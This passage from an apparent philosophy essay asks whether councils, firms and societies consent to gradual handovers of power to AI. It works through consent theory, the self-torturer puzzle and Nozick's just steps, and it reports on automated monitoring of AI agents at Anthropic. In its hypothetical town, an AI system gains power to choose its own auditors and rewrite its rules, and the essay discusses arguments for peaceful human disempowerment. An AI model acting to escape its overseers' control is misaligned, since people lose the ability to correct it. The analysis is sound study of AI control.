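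Simmons thought that Nozick's examples did not count against the principle, because the people in them receive benefits without accepting them. He imagined a neighbourhood with polluted water, where the residents vote to dig and maintain a well. Jones votes against it, announces that he will never consent to the scheme, and pays nothing. Then he takes water home from the well every night. Simmons held that Jones owes the others his share, though he plainly has not consented. Jones would still owe it if he repeated his refusal each time he took water.

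The example of Jones poses a problem for critics of AI who use it every day, because they cannot escape every obligation by loudly rejecting AI's authority. A chatbot is also what Simmons called a readily available benefit, one that people must go and get and can easily do without. He thought the principle applied most clearly to such benefits.

But Jones owes his neighbours a share of the cost of digging and maintaining the well, not obedience to the well or to the firm that dug it. Most chatbot users are also customers, and a customer who has paid her subscription has usually done her part. If users do owe more than the price, they most likely owe it to the people whose writing the companies used to train the models. Many of these people received nothing for it, and a user could repay them by supporting a law that required payment, but not by letting AI systems govern her.

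The defender can find a better case, in which fair play does require a person to do what an AI system tells her. Suppose a city's drivers use an AI system that sends some of them home by a slower road each evening to keep traffic moving. They all get home sooner on average, as long as most of them follow their assigned routes. A driver who signs up and enjoys the clear streets but ignores every slow route is treating the others unfairly. She owes it to the other drivers to follow the routes, but only while she uses the scheme. This duty gives her no reason to oppose them if they decide to close it down.

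An AI government would mostly provide benefits that people could not avoid without changing how they lived, such as safe streets and a reliable power supply. Simmons called these open benefits, and thought that a person accepts them only if she takes them willingly and knowingly, which requires her to understand that they come from a cooperative scheme and to think them worth what she must contribute. He imagined a tenant, Willie, whose neighbours all spend their weekends tending the gardens and verges. Willie likes the result but would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than give up his weekends. Simmons conceded that many people would call Willie a free rider, but thought they were wrong, because a travelling salesman who works in the neighbourhood all day enjoys it just as much, and nobody would expect him to help with the weeding.

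Someone who enjoys cheap electricity from a grid that AI runs, but would rather pay more and keep humans in charge, is in Willie's position. A reader who thinks Willie should do some weeding might say that this customer should pay more for electricity or put up with an occasional power cut at a busy time, but it would be strange to conclude that she has to accept the grid's operator as her government. Simmons also doubted that many citizens of existing states think of themselves as taking part in a joint venture, since they tend to see public services as something they buy with their taxes. People who pay a technology company are even less likely to think they are taking part in a joint venture.

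### Services that people cannot avoid

The user's consent and her acceptance of benefits both depend on her being able to do without AI. Chung and Schiff argue that people are losing this ability in public services. If people can file their taxes, prove their identity and claim welfare only through AI systems, they cannot take part in society without using them, and the exit that Locke's tacit consent assumes is "effectively nullified". They make a similar point about Hobbes, who treated continued obedience as a sign of acceptance. Someone who refuses to let an automated system decide her welfare claim may go without money for food, so her obedience shows only that she needs the money.

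Chung and Schiff support this with examples of services but do not estimate how many already lack an alternative. Their claim is therefore strongest as a warning about a particular kind of public service. It does not yet apply to the invented town, where residents can still fill in a paper form.

One proposed remedy is to replace consent, where opting out is impracticable, with safeguards that approximate the conditions under which people could give it. For example, a tax authority that uses AI could give citizens a set period before each major change to review and challenge the new rules. They would then have a proposal and a deadline, which most users of AI have never had. This would be a good reason to trust the system more, and might well make it fairer. But a taxpayer who objected to the new rules and lost would still have to file through the system, so her use of it would not be consent.

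The town will face the same problem if it withdraws the paper forms to save money. While the forms are available, the council can learn something from how many residents still choose them. Once they are gone, every permit will come through the AI system, and the council will be able to report that all applicants use it.

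## Agreeing to each step and agreeing to where the steps lead

The town's permit applicants never voted on its AI system, but the council voted to approve each of the six changes at an open meeting. A vote is express consent, so the argument from steps has an advantage over the arguments from silence and use, because nobody has to infer the council's consent. A critic has to dispute the step principle, which is that whoever consents to each step of a process consents to its result.

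The step principle is easiest to test when one person or body decides every step. Cases where many people each decide a part raise further problems, and Nozick's claim that just steps from a just starting point lead to a just result concerns such cases. But if the step principle fails for a single council, it can hardly hold for a whole society.

### Adding consents together

Suppose a woman agrees to take a blood thinner that her heart specialist prescribes. A month later her dentist, who does not know about the blood thinner, prescribes a painkiller, and she agrees to that too. She consented to each drug but not to the combination, because nobody had told her that the two together can cause severe bleeding.

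The same thing can happen to someone who knows everything relevant, so a defender can't settle the matter by replying that she only lacked information. Suppose a father with two sick sons signs one form that lets surgeons give one of his kidneys to the elder son and another that lets them give one to the younger, so that they can choose the better match. He understands both operations, but he has not agreed to lose both kidneys.

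The father signs both forms before either operation. If he had instead given one kidney in March and agreed in June to give the other, he would have been agreeing to live without kidneys. So separate consents can amount to consent to their combined result when a person gives the later one with the earlier ones in mind. This helps the defender, since the council approves its changes one after another, but only to the extent that the councillors remember the earlier changes and understand the combined effect of them all.

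Consent to an act also does not extend to everything the act causes. A patient who agrees to an operation does not agree to an infection caused by the surgeon's unwashed hands. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave a general reason for this in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), arguing that people consent to specific propositions that describe limited aspects of a situation, and that their consent does not transfer even to closely related propositions. For example, Oedipus agreed to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he never agreed to marry his mother. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill called consent "intransitive" for this reason.

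If O'Neill is right that agreeing to a step is different from agreeing to its result, the step principle is false. But applied strictly, her point would also cause problems for ordinary medicine. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out has not considered each stitch, yet the surgeon does not need her permission for each one. A critic of the step principle therefore has to explain why her consent covers the stitches but not an infection that results from the surgery.

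### How far one permission reaches

In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty defines the scope of a person's consent as the range of actions she permits by giving it. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates this with a friend who has permission to stay in her summer home while she is away. The friend might wonder whether he may also bring his partner or his dog.

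One view is that the permission covers whatever the owner intended to allow. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter of Dougherty's book, supports this view with the reason that controlling whether one consents has little value without also controlling what one consents to. Another view is that the owner must also succeed in telling her friend what she intends. Dougherty rejected both in favour of his Due Diligence Principle. Under this principle, the permission's scope depends on whether the reliable evidence, including evidence the friend had a duty to collect, sufficiently supports the belief that the owner meant to allow the dog. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if the friend were wrong, and if he is unsure, he can ask her.

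Approval of an earlier step does not cover a later one. Suppose that after the council let the system decide building permits, the supplier also had it set the town's budget, reasoning that the council clearly trusted the system. All three views would count against the supplier. The council had neither intended to allow this nor said that it would. Its trust in the system on permits is also weak evidence that it would trust the system with the budget, and with a year of public spending at stake, the supplier had a duty to ask.

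Dougherty's view is more helpful to a defender at the sixth step. He argued that the public meaning of a person's words matters more than her private intentions. If Woodard tells her friend to bring his dog while imagining a golden retriever, he may bring his labrador. Likewise, a councillor who voted to let the system amend its own rules is still bound by that vote, even if she says she only meant to let it correct spelling mistakes.

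Woodard objected that the Due Diligence Principle makes disputes hard to settle, because the two sides will often disagree about what the evidence supports. This matters especially in the town, where the council could settle a dispute about what it had permitted before the sixth step. After that step, the AI system would choose its own auditors and could rewrite the rules, so it could settle disputes about its own powers.

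Courts have sometimes read consent to medical treatment narrowly. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that he needed her consent for the left ear, even though he operated skilfully and meant to help her. A defender who argues that AI systems will govern well faces the same difficulty, because a good result does not change what people agreed to.

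### Accepting a risk

A patient agrees to a back operation after hearing that one patient in a hundred loses the feeling in a foot. If the surgeon operates carefully and this happens to her, he has not wronged her, because she accepted the risk. But she never agreed to the injury itself, so her consent would not excuse him if he cut the nerve on purpose.

People can also be responsible for results that nobody consented to. A man who lights a bonfire on a windy day is responsible if it burns his neighbour's fence, although neither of them agreed to that. So a defender may be right to blame a council for bringing a handover on itself, but this does not show that the council consented.

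Suppose that each step the town takes has an 80 percent chance of leading to the next. A councillor who votes for the first step then accepts about a 33 percent chance of reaching the sixth (0.8 to the fifth power). When she votes for the third step, the chance is about 51 percent, and at the fifth it is 80 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real odds for a town or a country. A councillor who did know the odds could not fairly claim later that the handover surprised her. But accepting a one-in-three chance of a handover is not the same as agreeing to one, and the sixth step still requires a council vote.

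### The town's six votes

In its first vote, the council agreed that the system would draft letters for officials to read and sign. The council could foresee that officials would soon sign good drafts quickly, and that somebody would suggest other uses. The vote also gave the system access to the town's files, which it would need to rank permit applications.

The second vote let the system set the order in which a clerk reviewed applications. The council could foresee that applications at the bottom of the list would wait longest. Ranking also produced a record of how often the clerk's decisions matched the system's, and that record made the third step possible. It would look like proof that the system was reliable, but seeing the ranking first may have influenced the clerk's decisions.

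In the third vote, the council agreed that the system's decisions on permits would stand unless a clerk objected. The council could foresee that objections would be rare and that the town would need fewer clerks. The savings then made it attractive to have the system prepare the budget.

The fourth vote let the system propose a budget for the council to debate. The council could foresee that members would argue about changes to the system's draft and spend less time on their own priorities. A budget can take effect without a vote only if somebody has already written it, so the fifth step depended on the fourth.

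In the fifth vote, the council agreed that a budget would take effect unless members voted it down. The council could foresee that in some years nobody would ask for a vote. The system could then govern for long periods without anyone approving what it did, and a proposal to let it update its own rules might look like routine maintenance.

In the sixth vote, the council agreed to let the system choose its own auditors and amend its own rules. Anyone who read the proposal carefully could have foreseen that the system could then remove the earlier safeguards. After this vote, no further step required the council's agreement.

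Only the sixth vote could have been consent to a handover. If the councillors understood it, their consent would have been just as valid without the other five votes. If they mistook it for routine maintenance, the earlier votes do not make up for that, because none of them was about giving up the final say. Either way, the step principle adds nothing to the council's consent. On Locke's view, the council had no power to give lawmaking away in any case.

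The earlier votes did make the sixth proposal look more ordinary, much as the fathers in Locke's account became kings without any visible change. Experiments on gradual requests are relevant to how strong this effect is. Because the earlier votes had this effect, the councillors are partly responsible for what followed, even those who voted for the first five steps and against the last.

### The self-torturer

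The sixth step is easy to pick out, but a process can end badly without any such step. In the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), for example, a man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down.

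Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so each week he has a good reason to take the money. But at setting 1,000 he has ten million dollars and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to switch the device off. He knows this all along, because at the start of each week he can try other settings before the dial returns to where it was.

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though the next $10,000 will look as attractive as ever when he gets there. As White (2015) reports in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, Quinn held that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if the man correctly anticipated all the facts when he chose it, including facts about his own preferences. So he may change his plan if he learns something new, but not merely because he would like the next payment.

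White objected that this explains only what goes wrong for people who made a plan. If the man never made one, expected to stop in good time, and went on to setting 1,000 anyway, he has not broken any plan, but he has clearly made a mistake.

Tenenbaum and Raffman raised a different objection in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose a woman plans to stop at setting 25 but changes her mind and stops at 26, which is still quite comfortable and leaves her richer. Her change of mind does not seem irrational.

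In their own solution, Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. A writer can always read one more newspaper article without endangering the book, but if she reads one every time she feels like it, she will never finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". A person who wants a life mostly free of pain must stop turning the dial at one of many acceptable settings, but she doesn't have to stop at any particular one.

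White thought their view was also incomplete. He proposed judging the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the beginning, whether or not he adopted one.

In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore discusses whether a person should take his own later choices into account. He compares only the results a person could reach while responding properly to his reasons. He rejects the view that the man at setting 0 need not worry about setting 1,000 because he could always stop at setting 1. He also rejects the view that the man should never start if he would in fact carry on to the end. A councillor at the town's first vote faces the same question about the sixth. The chance of reaching the sixth step may be a good reason to vote no, but it does not make a yes vote consent to that step.

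### What the self-torturer consented to

Quinn and his critics were asking what it is rational to do, which is a separate question from consent. The doctors have the man's permission for every increase. He knew the terms, including the ban on turning the dial down, and could have stopped any week.

But he never chose setting 1,000 over setting 0. In the last week he could choose only between settings 999 and 1,000, which felt the same. As Tenenbaum and Raffman point out, a person with his preferences would never pick the last setting if she could choose among all of them at once. So his agreement to each of the thousand increases is no evidence that he prefers setting 1,000 to setting 0. Similarly, people could agree to every increase in the power of AI and still prefer the arrangement they had before the first one.

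In another version of the case, the person forgets the earlier settings each week, thinks his pain comes from an accident and does not expect another offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider him reasonable at every step, since he does not know he is in a series. A council whose members change at each election, and whose reports describe only the latest proposal, is in a similar position. It could avoid this by listing all earlier changes in every new proposal.

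The same problem arises when each step carries a small risk instead of a small harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe smokers who accept the tiny cancer risk of the next cigarette but would not accept the total risk from a lifetime of smoking. If a government accepts a 1 percent chance of permanently losing control of an AI system, and does so seventy times, it has accepted about an even chance of losing control. It may never have considered that figure in any of the seventy decisions.

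### When no single step is the handover

Suppose the town never takes its sixth step. Instead, its fifteen councillors agree each year to add one to the number of votes needed to reject the system's budget or change this rule. The number starts at eight, a bare majority, and reaches fifteen after seven increases. Any budget then passes if even one councillor is absent or declines to reject it. The council has lost the final say in practice, though not through any single increase.

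On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, the council could go badly wrong without casting a single mistaken vote. So showing that each vote was reasonable is not enough to justify the result, and a critic can object to the result without identifying a mistaken vote. Nor can the council have consented to losing the final say through any of these votes if none of them was about that.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argued that Tenenbaum and Raffman's reasoning fails even in the self-torturer's own case. He worried that such puzzles may only be examples of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Some philosophers answer that there is an exact number of grains at which it stops being a heap, though nobody can know the number. If they are right, one of the seven increases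 may have been the handover. But the councillors could not have known which one, so they still could not have knowingly agreed to it.

The council could follow Quinn's advice and decide at the outset that the number will never go above ten. Tenenbaum and Raffman could fairly reply that stopping at eleven would be no disaster, but the limit would still make the council discuss where the increases were leading before going any further. Even without a limit, White's approach would let residents ask what limit would have been reasonable and criticise the council for passing it.

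Keeping records would also help. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a reply to Quinn by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who pointed out that a self-torturer who described each setting many times would find small differences. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next 96 percent of the time. The town could similarly record how many of the system's budgets the council changed each year, to make a slow decline visible.

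### When agreeing to the steps is enough

The step principle seems right in some cases, and the defender's best argument starts from one of them. Suppose the owner of a company decides, with a lawyer's help, to give it to her daughter in ten yearly gifts, each a tenth of the shares. She can stop in any year. She loses her majority with the fifth gift and owns nothing after the tenth. Although she signed ten small gifts instead of one large one, she still agreed to give the company away, and so she consented to giving up control gradually and permanently.

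Her case suggests exact conditions. A person who consents to each step of a process also consents to its result if:

1. She knows before the first step what the result would be and that the steps lead to it.
2. At each step she knows how far the process has gone and what the next step would make possible.
3. She can stop at any step without serious loss.
4. She knows which step is her last chance to stop or go back.
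5. She and the others involved understand that by continuing she agrees to the result as well as to the next step.
6. What she gives up is hers to give.

The owner meets all six conditions. The self-torturer knows the whole path and can stop in any week, but he fails the fifth condition because each turn of the dial expresses agreement to only one more setting. The town's council fails the first condition because nobody described the result to it before the first vote. It also fails the fifth and, on Locke's view, the sixth. The fourth is hard to meet as the votes add up, because nobody can say which increase is the last chance. The council could solve this by choosing an early increase, treating it as the last chance, and voting then on the whole series.

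Under these conditions, taking steps can be a good way to consent, and people may even have reason to prefer it, because they can learn from each step before taking the next. But the conditions require somebody to state where the steps lead, and those who say that humanity is already consenting by steps cannot point to anyone who has stated this and asked for agreement.

### Broad and renewed consent

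A defender may think the first condition too strict, because nobody can describe every AI system that will exist in twenty years. Medical research has faced a similar problem. Between 2006 and 2010, about half a million people gave samples and health information to UK Biobank for use in studies nobody had yet thought of. They agreed to health-related research in general, an arrangement researchers call broad consent. They may withdraw at any time.

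Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argued that consent cannot be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. A form that listed every possible study would be so long that few volunteers would understand it. But people still need to understand what they are authorising. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires this in addition to competence and voluntariness. A UK Biobank volunteer can understand the general purpose of the research without knowing the details of each study.

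A dispute in Arizona shows how broad consent can go wrong. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. Many believed it was for research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and return the remaining blood. Because the case was settled, no court decided how far the donors' consent reached. Under Dougherty's principle, the researchers should probably have asked again, since they could have known how sensitive these subjects were.

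Asking again is also ordinary research practice. Clinical trial researchers have to tell participants about important new findings that might make them want to leave, and often ask them to sign a consent form again. Some projects have a website where participants decide about each new study. Renewed consent suits a process that changes, although asking too often may lead people to agree without reading.

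The town council could agree at the start that the system may take on certain kinds of administrative work, then vote again each year on the whole arrangement, with a list of the changes so far. This would count as valid consent to the first five steps, even if nobody could predict exactly how the system would do the work.

It would not cover the sixth step. Both models rely on people being able to leave, and the sixth step ends the council's power to do so. A trial participant who has agreed to years of scans must still consent separately before a surgeon removes her lung. Likewise, a council or country that had agreed broadly to AI administration would need to decide separately on a handover, and the question put to it would need to state that the loss of control is permanent.

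### How much of its own work Anthropic delegates to Claude

Coding at the AI company Anthropic is a real example of step-by-step delegation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A headline in The Decoder put the share at over 90 percent.

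In September 2026, Anthropic added a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported that this share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, which appears to be the latest figure. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, doing large parts under close direction. Anthropic had found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

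The numbers depend on Claude's judgment. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI systems had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated the tasks were. The rise is strikingly large, but no outside group has confirmed it yet.

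This is still delegation, because Anthropic's staff can take the work back. But much of the supervision is automatic too. Raj reported that about 30,000 AI agents ran on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked all their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reached a human.

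*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article in The Next Web, reported that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the slowest part of the process. This gives Anthropic an obvious reason to take the further step of letting AI do more of the review. But a manager who agreed to let Claude write code did not also agree to let it approve code.

Anthropic's leaders control how the company uses Claude, and its researchers presumably decided in many cases how much of a task to delegate. They also had a better idea of where the steps might lead than the town's council did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes people far more productive while they keep overall control, or AI systems improve themselves fully. So the company may have come close to meeting the knowledge conditions for its own work. Ghaffary reported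 in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that one employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation ended only his own part in the work.

Anthropic did not ask its customers or the public to agree to the increases. People outside the company learned of the February and August figures together in September, too late to object to any of the rises in between. Anthropic wrote that "the public needs more information", which makes it hard to argue that the public knew enough to consent.

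Allowing it to continue does not show that elected governments agreed on the public's behalf, though a defender might say so. In the United States, Donald Trump dismissed fears about the risks of AI as "a hoax" that same month and rejected new rules. If he thought the danger was imaginary, he did not accept it on the public's behalf.

Anthropic can stop delegating its own work, but according to The Next Web, it thought a pause by one company would not stop the wider process and would only change which company led. It wanted a way for companies in several countries to slow down together and check that the others had done so. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements, so outsiders may be able to follow later increases more closely, but they will still have no vote on them.

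## Many people's separate choices and the result nobody chose

The town's council cast all six votes itself, so it could at least have asked what they would add up to. When AI spreads through a whole society, millions of people and firms each decide about their own part of it, and nobody decides on the combined result.

### The railway at Ithaca

The economist Alfred Kahn described this problem in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains in May 1959. The railway was the only way to get there in every season, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little to continue, and commuters were dismayed when it closed. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story.

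Each traveller chose only how to make a particular journey. A woman who flew to New York on a clear day in June could still want the train to be there in January. The company had to decide whether to close the line, but nobody asked her whether it should, or what she would pay each year to keep it open. Her ticket purchases were poor evidence of how she would have answered.

People's regret at losing the train does not prove that the closure was a mistake, because they may have been unwilling to pay what it cost to run. If the company had offered everyone in the area a yearly subscription and too few had bought one, closing the line would have been reasonable.

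Something similar could happen at a bank. Customers use its AI adviser because it answers at midnight, the branches empty, and the bank closes them. A customer who has used the AI fifty times, but only to ask about exchange rates, may still want to talk to a person on the day her husband dies.

### A thousand delegations

The combined result of people's choices can be far from what any of them wants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of a country's 1,000 people can hand some of her affairs to an AI system. Doing so is worth 5 to her, but it leaves everyone in the country, including her, worse off by 0.01 because it slightly weakens the human institutions they all rely on. If *k* people delegate, each of them ends up with 5 − 0.01*k*, and everyone else loses 0.01*k*.

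| People who delegate | Result for each who delegates | Result for each who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4.99 | −0.01 |
| 500 | 0 | −5 |
| 999 | −4.99 | −9.99 |
| 1,000 | −5 | – |

Each delegation brings 5 to the person who delegates and takes 0.01 from everyone in the population, a total loss of 10. A person is therefore 4.99 better off if she delegates, whatever the others do. So everyone delegates, and everyone ends up at −5. The same problem arises whenever the gain from delegating is larger than the loss to one person and smaller than the loss to all of them together. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

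Nobody forced anybody to delegate. Yet if the 1,000 could vote, they would all choose a country where nobody delegates over one where everyone does. The self-torturer at least made all thousand choices himself, whereas each person here makes only one.

Ignorance does not explain the result, which is the same if everyone knows the figures. If a woman expects the other 999 to delegate, refusing would leave her at −9.99 instead of −5 and improve each other person's result by only 0.01. She delegates knowing what will happen, but her choice does not show that she accepts −5, because she had no way to refuse it. The students who used TikTok but would have paid to have it switched off for the whole campus were in much the same position.

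### If everyone gains

Now suppose that each delegation takes only 0.001 from every person. When all 1,000 delegate, each loses 1 in total and ends up with 4. Everyone is better off than if nobody had delegated, and would presumably vote for the result.

The people have a good outcome that they would have agreed to, but nobody voted for it. For small and reversible matters, that may be enough. If people delegate their route choices to a navigation program that shortens everyone's journeys, it would be odd to complain that the country never held a referendum.

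Consent adds more when the result is a handover. The figure of 4 is a forecast, and people who agree to a permanent arrangement based on it accept the risk that it is wrong. People who never agreed could fairly complain if it was wrong, and they could not undo the arrangement. Voting also lets each person decide what the result is worth to her. Someone who cares a great deal about living under laws that people make might value it below zero, and a planner estimating the figures for her could easily miss this.

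Some people can also lose even when the average person gains. Suppose that only 900 of the 1,000 delegate. Each of them ends up with 4.1, and the other 100 lose 0.9 each, though they never chose to delegate. If the 900 needed the agreement of the 100, they could pay each of the 100 0.9 in compensation, at a cost of only 0.1 per delegator. Without that requirement, the 900 have no reason to offer compensation.

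### Nozick's just steps

A defender could stop claiming that anyone agreed to the result and argue instead that it wrongs nobody. Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". His principle concerns justice, whereas the step principle concerns consent. If Nozick is right, a situation that nobody chose can still be just.

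Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with whatever share of wealth the reader thinks fair. During the season, a million fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anybody else. The fans were entitled to their money and gave it to him freely. He asked what could be unjust about the new distribution.

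Nozick held that whatever results from voluntary exchanges from a fair start is just, and he applied this principle to power as well as money. In one of his stories, people who want cash sell shares in the right to make particular decisions about their own lives, such as what work to do or whom to fight. Some of them end up with a single owner who controls nearly everything they do. Nozick wrote that since this "very extensive domination" came about through such exchanges, it is not unjust, even if some people find it intolerable.

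Nozick also denied that people have a general right to a say in decisions that affect them. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him as their conductor, and most would probably have had to take worse jobs if he retired, but they had no right to vote on his retirement.

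The principle covers the 1,000 people only if each delegation is a just step, and that depends on what causes the loss of 0.01. If a translator earns less because her customers now prefer AI, then on Nozick's view nobody has violated her rights. If she loses because an AI company copied her work without permission or its power station polluted her air, the step may not have been just. The philosopher Gordon Barnes accused Nozick of neglecting practical, empirical questions like these. *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers, 2017) defends the Chamberlain argument against Barnes, but anyone applying it to AI will have to answer some of those questions.

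### AI systems that grow rich lawfully

Several writers have argued for letting AI systems earn, own and trade. Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes legal freedoms for AI systems that can plan and act on their own. Barnett thought that any systems with goals their makers did not intend would have less reason to deceive people if they could pursue those goals openly within the law.

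His follow-up, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, defends what he calls "peaceful human disempowerment". Humans would lose most of their share of the world's wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, but without violence or theft, and they would keep at least some of their rights. If this happened as AI replaced people in many small steps, it would be gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence without any seizure of power.

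Barnett compared humanity to the landowning aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Their class lost its dominance over one or two centuries, but the new wealth mostly did not come at their expense, and many of them prospered. His main moral argument is that it is wrong to deny someone freedom because of what they are made of. People let children grow up, gain adult freedoms and use them to become powerful, so he sees no reason to refuse the same to an AI system with a sufficiently sophisticated mind. He accepts that people should extend these freedoms slowly, because they have long experience with children and none with such systems.

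A commenter asked how AI systems would get rich, since humans start with all the wealth and, if AI systems are easy to copy, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them. Barnett replied that most freed slaves also started with nothing but their labour. He thought AI systems could earn more than their costs at least until they became common, and perhaps for longer if regulation made new ones expensive to create. If wages did fall to running costs, the AI systems would work for human owners and save nothing, so lawful trade by itself would leave power with those owners.

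Other proposals rest more on safety. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued in the *Virginia Law Review* that giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let them make many small trades with humans, and that both sides would then do better by keeping the peace. Guive Assadi favoured similar rights, but he said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026) that Salib and Goldstein imagined AI systems still wanting to employ humans, for example to maintain data centres. He argued instead in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI system with property would not want others to seize human property, for fear that its own would be next. He pointed out that the other 49 American states could take about $1 trillion in wealth from Alaskans but don't.

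Alaskans also vote in national elections and have friends and relatives in the other states, so their safety only partly supports Assadi's view. Even if he is right, people could keep their houses and savings under rulers they had not chosen.

None of these writers claims that people would be consenting to the final result. Barnett said that the law should give AI systems whatever freedoms and limits do most for the combined welfare of humans and AI systems. By that test, a change that left each of the 1,000 people 5 worse off might still be right if AI systems gained enough from it, although the futures he describes leave people better off. A defender who wants to say that nobody would be wronged must add something like Nozick's principle.

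### Cohen's reply

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought Nozick had concluded too much from the fans' choices. In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, Cohen (2009) observed that a fan who pays 25 cents to watch basketball may not have thought about the power Chamberlain will gain when a million others do the same, and that she might have kept her money if she had.

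Cohen returned to the principle in *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, using the example of a diamond that one person sells to another for almost nothing because both think it is glass. Neither has done anything unjust, but once they discover the truth, few people would think it perfectly just for the buyer to keep the stone and refuse to discuss it. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a jeweller keep a stone he had bought from a woman for a dollar, even though it turned out to be an uncut diamond worth about $700.

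A firm rule about sales makes sense partly because that woman lost only her own diamond. Cohen's other objection concerned people who make no exchange. Nozick had said that the sale leaves their shares untouched. Cohen replied that what a person can do with her share depends on what other people hold. For example, if one company buys every house in a district, a tenant may have the same savings as before, but she now has to accept that company's terms or move away.

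People born later are the clearest case, since they had no part in the exchanges. Locke thought that parents could not bind their children by agreement, but parents can leave them a world where others already own almost everything. Nozick's story about shares raises this problem too. The shares end up spread across the whole population, but a child who inherits shares only when her parents die is, he wrote, "powerless over others" for most of her adult life.

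The fans might also care about equality and still buy tickets. According to the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005), each fan may be unwilling to give up the basketball unless she knows that enough others will too. Cohen suggested a democratically approved tax, which would let them all buy tickets without risking the equality they value. The 1,000 people in the example could vote for a tax of 5 on each delegation, which would turn a private gain of 4.99 into a loss of 0.01.

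Nozick would object on behalf of anyone who did not want the tax. Some fans may care more about basketball than about equality, and the money is theirs to spend. On his view, people who dislike the result may try to persuade the fans or refuse to trade with them, but nobody has a right to veto what two other people freely exchange.

### Whether anyone can buy the right to rule

In all of Nozick's examples, the person choosing has a right to decide. The woman may marry whom she likes, and Toscanini may retire. Political power does not usually belong to anyone in this way. A member of parliament who sells her vote commits a crime, however willing the buyer, and a mayor cannot leave his office to his daughter. If AI systems bought every house in the invented town, they would not gain any right to set its taxes.

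If this is correct, AI systems could get rich through steps that were each just and still have no right to rule. A handover would need a separate decision by people entitled to make it. The history of the aristocracy that Barnett cites fits this view better than a theory of power by purchase. In Britain, industrialists grew rich through trade, but the old order lost much of its political power through public decisions. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and in 1911 it took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws. People debated each change openly, and some of those who lost power voted for it.

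A Nozickian can answer that the right to rule begins with individuals, who may sell it like anything else. Nozick also explained how a state could arise without anyone deciding to found one. People pay agencies to protect them, one agency comes to dominate its territory, and it becomes a state. An AI company that sold security could perhaps become a state in the same way.

But this agency has only the rights that individuals could transfer to it. It may protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, and it must compensate those whom it stops from enforcing their own rights. It may not decide anything else about a person's life unless she has sold it the right to. So even on Nozick's theory, a handover by just steps would require nearly everybody to sell nearly all their rights, which is far more than they do by buying a chatbot subscription. Those who refused would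 keep their rights.

The wealth of AI systems could still be harmful. AI systems that owned the power grid, the newspapers and most employers might get what they wanted from an elected parliament without having any right to command it. If they had bought all of these lawfully, Nozick would have no objection. A democrat could still support limits on what one owner may hold, like those many countries place on owning newspapers and broadcasters, because without them the parliament may keep its right to decide but become too weak to use it.

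### Delegating because rivals do

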